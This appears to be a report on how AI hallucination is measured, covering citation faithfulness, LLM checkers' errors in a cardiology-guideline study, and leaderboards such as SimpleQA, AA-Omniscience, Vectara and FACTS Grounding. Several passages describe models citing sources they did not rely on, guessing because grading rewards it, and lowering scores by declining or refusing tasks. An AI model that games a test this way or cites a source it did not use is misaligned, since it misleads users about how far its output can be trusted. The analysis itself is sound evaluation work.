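In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation "correct" if the source supports the sentence and "faithful" if the model relied on the source. "Faithful" has a different meaning in research on summaries. They call citing a source without relying on it "post-rationalization". In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful in this sense.

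The distinction matters more to someone who trusts the citation without checking than to someone who reads the page and finds the sentence there, because a model that works from memory will also repeat outdated information, and the page it finds may not support it. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which ChatGPT answered from memory and a program then attached the closest passage to each sentence. On one set of questions, the answers were almost as correct as those ChatGPT wrote from retrieved passages, but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%.

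Neither citation recall nor precision can detect post-rationalization, since both compare only the finished sentence with the source. To detect it, researchers have to find out how the model produced the sentence, for example by changing a year in the source and checking whether the answer changes too.

### How often the checker is wrong

LLM judges are better at finding a source than at deciding whether it supports a claim. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check about 120 claims from ten answers, which took about ten hours. Their LLM judge agreed with the pair's final labels on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of content before resolving their disagreements. The judge's three-point lead over a rival built on OpenAI's web search amounts to only about four claims.

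*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* gives the most detailed account of a checker's mistakes. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European guidelines from memory, so the study didn't test citations. But the checker, GPT-4.1 mini, did the same job as a citation judge. It read up to five passages for each claim and decided whether they supported it. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving the passages and ran each three times. The checker flagged claims as contradicting the guidelines 606 times, and the researchers examined every flag.

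| Researchers' verdict | Flags |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the checker was wrong | 235 |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 |
| The claim matches a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Only 47% of the flags were true errors, so a study that trusted the checker would have reported about twice as many errors as there were. The exact share is uncertain because, although a clinician confirmed the true errors, the paper doesn't describe a similar check of the other labels. When GPT-5.4 read the same passages, it agreed with the checker on 113 of the 235 flags that the researchers had labeled as the checker's mistakes. If the checker was right about all 113, 66% of its flags were true errors. A stricter reviewer might also count the 37 claims from other versions as errors,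 since a doctor who follows an outdated guideline may give the wrong treatment.

Many flags were repeats, and the 284 came from just 59 distinct errors:

| Type of error | Distinct errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong number, such as a dose or threshold | 25 |
| Wrong strength or logic, such as "is recommended" for "should be considered" | 14 |
| Wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 |
| Wrong group of patients | 6 |
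| Part of the guideline cited for something it doesn't contain | 6 |

Most of these are small changes to real recommendations, and none is an invented guideline. A reader who only checks that the guideline exists and covers the topic would miss nearly all of them.

A single run of the checker also missed most of the 59 errors, catching between 36% and 41% depending on how it retrieved passages. Three runs together caught between 71% and 80%. The checker's true sensitivity is probably lower, because the 59 include only errors that it flagged at least once.

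Letting a model correct every flagged claim can introduce errors when so many flags are wrong. The researchers' system rewrote flagged claims automatically and removed most of the errors, but 17 of the 49 genuine errors in the final answers came from the rewriting. In some cases, the checker rejected a correct claim and the model replaced it with a wrong one. The researchers suggest adding a simpler program that compares the numbers and the wording of recommendations directly. They estimate it would have caught four of the five errors from the expert review mentioned earlier.

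## Public leaderboards and what question answering leaves unmeasured

The hallucination rates most people see come from public leaderboards and the reports AI companies publish with new models. Many are based on tests where a model answers short factual questions from memory, and others on tests where it summarizes articles it is given. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, and neither covers all four errors in the invented scribe's note.

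### Short questions with one right answer

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single correct answer. A grading model marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In 2025 OpenAI published these results for two of its smaller models:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

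On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers because it guessed whenever it didn't know.

A newer test, AA-Omniscience, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without web access and are told that declining is better than answering wrongly.

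One question asks for the heating value of a fuel made from coal, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so a grading model would mark "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator excludes the questions the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. On the SimpleQA results above, the rate would be 99% for o4-mini (75 of 76) and 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini (26 of 78).

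The current leaders' rates differ greatly. The rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and from the test's own page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. "Effort" is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
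| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A rate of 59% doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 shows how large the difference can be. It has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so Fable must have answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Those are 12 of the 21 in every 100 that it didn't get right, for a hallucination rate of about 57%. (Rounding in the published scores means it could be anything from 51% to 63%.)

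Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, had a hallucination rate of only 26% on the original version of the test. But it got 16% of the questions right, so it answered about 22% of them incorrectly, nearly twice Fable's share. Someone who asks both models the same difficult questions will probably get more false answers from Haiku. The hallucination rate is more useful for judging how much to trust a model on a topic where it can answer few questions correctly.

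A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current board, 8%, but it is a tiny model that can't know much about 42 specialist topics and presumably declines most of the questions. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Its net score, also zero, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in Jackson and colleagues' original results.

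Changes to the question set also make rates harder to compare over time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models could answer, which lowered most models' net scores. The rise to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November may therefore come partly or entirely from the new question set.

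These tests are popular partly because a program can grade thousands of short answers cheaply, anyone can check a disputed answer, and the results hardly change when the test is repeated. Memorisation of published questions doesn't seem to be a serious problem either, since net scores on AA-Omniscience's public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models. Unlike a plain accuracy score, the tests also reveal guessing.

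### Why grading can reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that developers encourage models to guess by grading them on tests where a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing has the higher expected score even if the chance is only 1%. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

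Kalai and colleagues also show that some errors arise when a model first learns to imitate text, before anyone grades its answers. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. They expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. Later training could teach it to say it doesn't know, but not if that reply counts as a failure on the tests developers care about.

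Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model in advance how many. If a correct answer earns one point and p is the model's chance of being right, then

expected score from guessing = p − (1 − p) × penalty

Guessing raises the expected score only when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than penalty ÷ (1 + penalty). With a penalty of one point, guessing is worthwhile above 50% confidence, while a penalty of nine points raises the threshold to 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the penalties added to the main benchmarks, because adding one hallucination test won't change much if all the others still reward guessing.

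AA-Omniscience's net score deducts only one point for each wrong answer, so it still rewards fairly risky guesses. Suppose a model is 60% confident on each of 100 questions, and its confidence is accurate. If it answers them all, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, for a net score of 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. If it declines them all, both numbers are zero. Answering therefore raises both the net score and the hallucination rate, which is how Fable can lead the board on net score with a hallucination rate above 50%.

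Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss single questions. For open-ended text such as a biography, they suggest counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they add that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods. This extension works for invented facts, but in summaries and notes the easiest way to avoid a wrong statement is to leave the point out. If a test penalises false statements and ignores omissions, developers who train for it will get short notes with gaps.

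An AI scribe might be 70% sure that a patient said "penicillin" when asked about allergies. If it must be 90% sure before writing something down, it should leave the allergy out, and the next doctor may prescribe penicillin. The best note would list a possible penicillin allergy and mark the recording as unclear. Short-answer grading has no score for this kind of response, which neither gives a definite answer nor declines to answer. A test of clinical notes needs such a score, as well as a penalty for omitting the allergy.

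### Leaderboards based on a source

Vectara has run a public leaderboard for summaries since 2023. Each model summarises the same collection of articles, and the company's checker, HHEM, scores every summary against its article. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below HHEM's usual cut-off of 0.5. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, and limits the summary to 20% of the article's length.

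A model may also refuse to summarise a text. Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, so a model could improve its rate by refusing difficult articles. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles that each model summarised, and its chart of the best 25 models in late 2025 included only those that summarised at least 95%.

By then, the best models' scores were so close that the leaderboard hardly distinguished them. Vectara replaced the original 1,000 articles with 7,731 new ones, about half of which it classes as highly complex. The new articles cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and the longest have 32,000 tokens. One is a passage from a computer chip's technical manual, full of pin numbers and register names.

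Rates rose sharply on the new leaderboard because it used harder articles and a new prompt, not because the models had become worse at summarising. Rates from the old and new boards therefore aren't comparable. On the new board, Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had hallucinations in 13.6% of its summaries, and GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%.

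A longer summary has more chances to contain an error, so longer articles can raise the rate even if a model makes no more mistakes per sentence. Models that write more will also look worse. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, so readers can at least see which models are wordy.

The larger collection reduces the effect of chance. With 1,000 articles, the 95% margin of error on a rate of 13.6% is about 2.1 percentage points, and with 7,731 it is 0.8 points. But more articles don't correct the checker's mistakes. If HHEM wrongly flags one model's writing style more often than another's, the board will show a difference that doesn't exist, and the large sample will make it look reliable. Vectara also sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it benefits from showing that leading models need them. Tamber and colleagues describe a newer Vectara board that uses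 FaithJudge, the method that gives an LLM judge marked examples, and includes tasks besides summaries.

Google's FACTS Grounding, released in December 2024, uses more varied requests. Each of its 1,719 examples pairs a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a request for a summary, an explanation or an answer to a question. Three LLM judges from different companies decide whether the document supports the whole response, and the score averages their verdicts. Using judges from several companies reduces the risk that one judge will favour its own company's model.

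The FACTS judges first reject any response that doesn't properly address the request. Without that step, a model could score well by writing one safe sentence. Vectara's board has no such step, so a summary that leaves out the article's main finding scores as well as one that includes it, as long as everything in it is supported. The FACTS rule catches only the worst omissions, though. The judges could accept a discharge summary that covers a patient's illness, treatment and follow-up but leaves out an allergy.

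### Whether the two kinds of test agree

The results for GPT-5 suggest that one general tendency to make things up is too simple an explanation for most errors. If it were the cause, models that guess on questions would also add unsupported details to summaries, and a buyer could use either kind of board. Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed to get right. More than 10% of its summaries on Vectara's new board contained hallucinations. Yet the University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* reports that it came first among 37 models in a Chinese-language test, which combined errors about the world with failures to follow the given context.

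The obvious way to compare two boards is a rank correlation, which measures how similarly they order the same models. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. Imagine that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a question-answering board and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on a summary board. Four models differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

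With only five models, a correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence of agreement. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and eight of these would give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce one that high about 7% of the time. A correlation of 0.45 across 20 models would be stronger evidence. These calculations assume the models are independent, but several models from one company, or one model at several effort settings, are not. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on AA-Omniscience nearly triples between medium and high effort, so the choice of setting alone could change the order.

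Results from a handful of well-known models can't show whether models that do well at answering questions also do well at summarising. A Tom's Hardware headline (Martindale, 2026, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*) called Carbon the frontier model "least likely to hallucinate". A hospital choosing a model to summarise records shouldn't assume that such a claim applies to that task.

### What the laboratories publish

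OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, its 2025 report on the model's safety and performance, included a test closer to ordinary use. The company gave the models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them search the web. A grading model, which also had web access, then extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them. It found at least one major error in 4.8% of responses by GPT-5 with reasoning, compared with 22% for the older o3.

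Human reviewers agreed with the grader on 75% of a sample of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and thought the grader was usually better at finding errors. Even so, that much disagreement could considerably change a rate as low as 4.8%. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because the same grader judged both.

This kind of test covers long answers and realistic topics, which tests made of short questions don't. But the grader checks claims against the web, so the test measures factuality. If a user pastes in the minutes of a private meeting and asks for a summary, a web search can't show whether the summary assigns each task to the right person. The grader would need the minutes, and it would have to check the summary for omissions as well as errors.

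Anthropic's system cards separate factual hallucinations from "input hallucinations". The factual tests resemble SimpleQA and count correct, incorrect and declined answers. The input tests check whether a model behaves as though it had received something it hadn't. For example, a user may ask about an attached report without attaching one, and the model should say the report is missing instead of describing it.

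The input tests are more relevant to AI scribes, since a model that describes a missing attachment is making much the same mistake as a scribe that records a physical examination during a telephone call. But they are easier than most real documentation tasks, because a missing report is obvious to anyone who checks. In the invented consultation, the model has the full wording and can still write "acid reflux" for "possibly acid reflux".

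### Errors that short questions don't register

If a good model is given the invented consultation and asked whether the blood test has happened, it will almost certainly answer that the doctor plans to book it for next week. If asked whether the patient has any allergies, it will mention the rash from penicillin. The same model might still write a note that records the test as done and leaves out the rash. Each question directs the model to the relevant fact, but when writing a note it has to select the facts itself, without a prompt to check the status of each test. Experiments with planted omissions found a similar effect in LLM judges, which did better when they had a list of facts to look for.

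SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience are further from note-writing than this, because they don't give the model a source. A model can't leave out an important part of a consultation when its only task is to supply a name or a number. With longer questions, a grader can detect omissions if it has a list of facts that the answer should contain. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a software question-answering test, because it was more likely to omit key facts. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience doesn't reflect that change.

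Lost hedges are harder to test with short questions, because question-writers remove the cases where they could occur. AA-Omniscience requires every question to have one exact answer, which rules out "What is the patient's diagnosis?" for the invented consultation, where the doctor has only a suspicion. The test measures how well a model recognises its own uncertainty, but a scribe also has to preserve the doctor's. A model may be correctly confident that burning pain after meals is usually reflux, and therefore drop the "possibly" that the doctor chose to include.

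Recording a plan as done is a similar mistake about the status of a fact. Most reference questions concern settled matters, such as the year of a court decision, so grading them doesn't require distinguishing completed events from planned ones. If the question is which test the doctor discussed, "blood test" is correct whether the test has been done or is only planned.

Wrong attribution is also possible only when the source has more than one speaker or document. If a patient says that a relative has diabetes and the note lists the patient as diabetic, the word appears in the transcript and the only error is who has the disease. In a report with citations, the equivalent is a correct figure credited to the wrong paper. AA-Omniscience deliberately avoids questions that depend on a particular source, except in fields such as law where the source is part of the knowledge. That is sensible for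 a test of general knowledge, but it removes nearly every chance to make this kind of error.

Misplaced emphasis may involve no false statement. A note could spend three sentences on the clinic's busy telephone line and mention the penicillin rash in the last four words of a paragraph about diet. A reviewer who checked each claim would find nothing wrong, and a check against a list of required facts would find the allergy present, but a hurried doctor might still miss it. Neither the summary leaderboards nor the question-answering tests measure misplaced emphasis, and it is difficult to see how a program could do so without a rule about what the reader needs first.

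Leaderboards fail to measure the severity of errors more because of their scoring than because of their questions. AA-Omniscience gives the same penalty for the wrong year of a court decision as for the wrong dose of a drug. Artificial Analysis publishes separate results for health questions, which helps, but health questions also vary in importance. Kalai and colleagues' penalties would allow an evaluator to give more weight to dangerous mistakes, but experts would first have to decide how dangerous each wrong answer was. Vectara's board has the same limitation, since it counts one hallucination whether a summary makes a trivial addition or reverses the article's main finding.

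### What source-based tests miss

Question answering is still a reasonable test of what it measures. People often ask chatbots for facts without supplying a document, and a model that declines to answer when it lacks the facts is much safer than one that guesses. A summarization leaderboard can't show which kind of model a user has, because its articles contain everything the summary needs and the prompt tells the model to use nothing else. A model that invents answers whenever it lacks the facts could still score very well on it.

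Guessing matters in documentation too, because real sources have gaps. In Fox and colleagues' audit of AI scribes, a patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. The scribe needed to avoid guessing, which AA-Omniscience rewards. Tests that supply a clean transcript would not have produced that error. Vectara's prompt lets a model decline only the whole article, so the leaderboard doesn't test whether a model would mark one missing detail as unclear and summarise the rest.

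Some newer tests check finished work in more than one way. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a test from the legal AI company Harvey, in which AI agents complete 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges compare each document with a list of things it should contain, which can reveal omissions, and check it against the source documents for hallucinations. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every requirement on the list. This scoring would penalise the invented examination in the scribe's note, and also the missing allergy if the allergy was on the list. This kind of test costs far more than marking one-word answers because experts have to write a separate list for every task.
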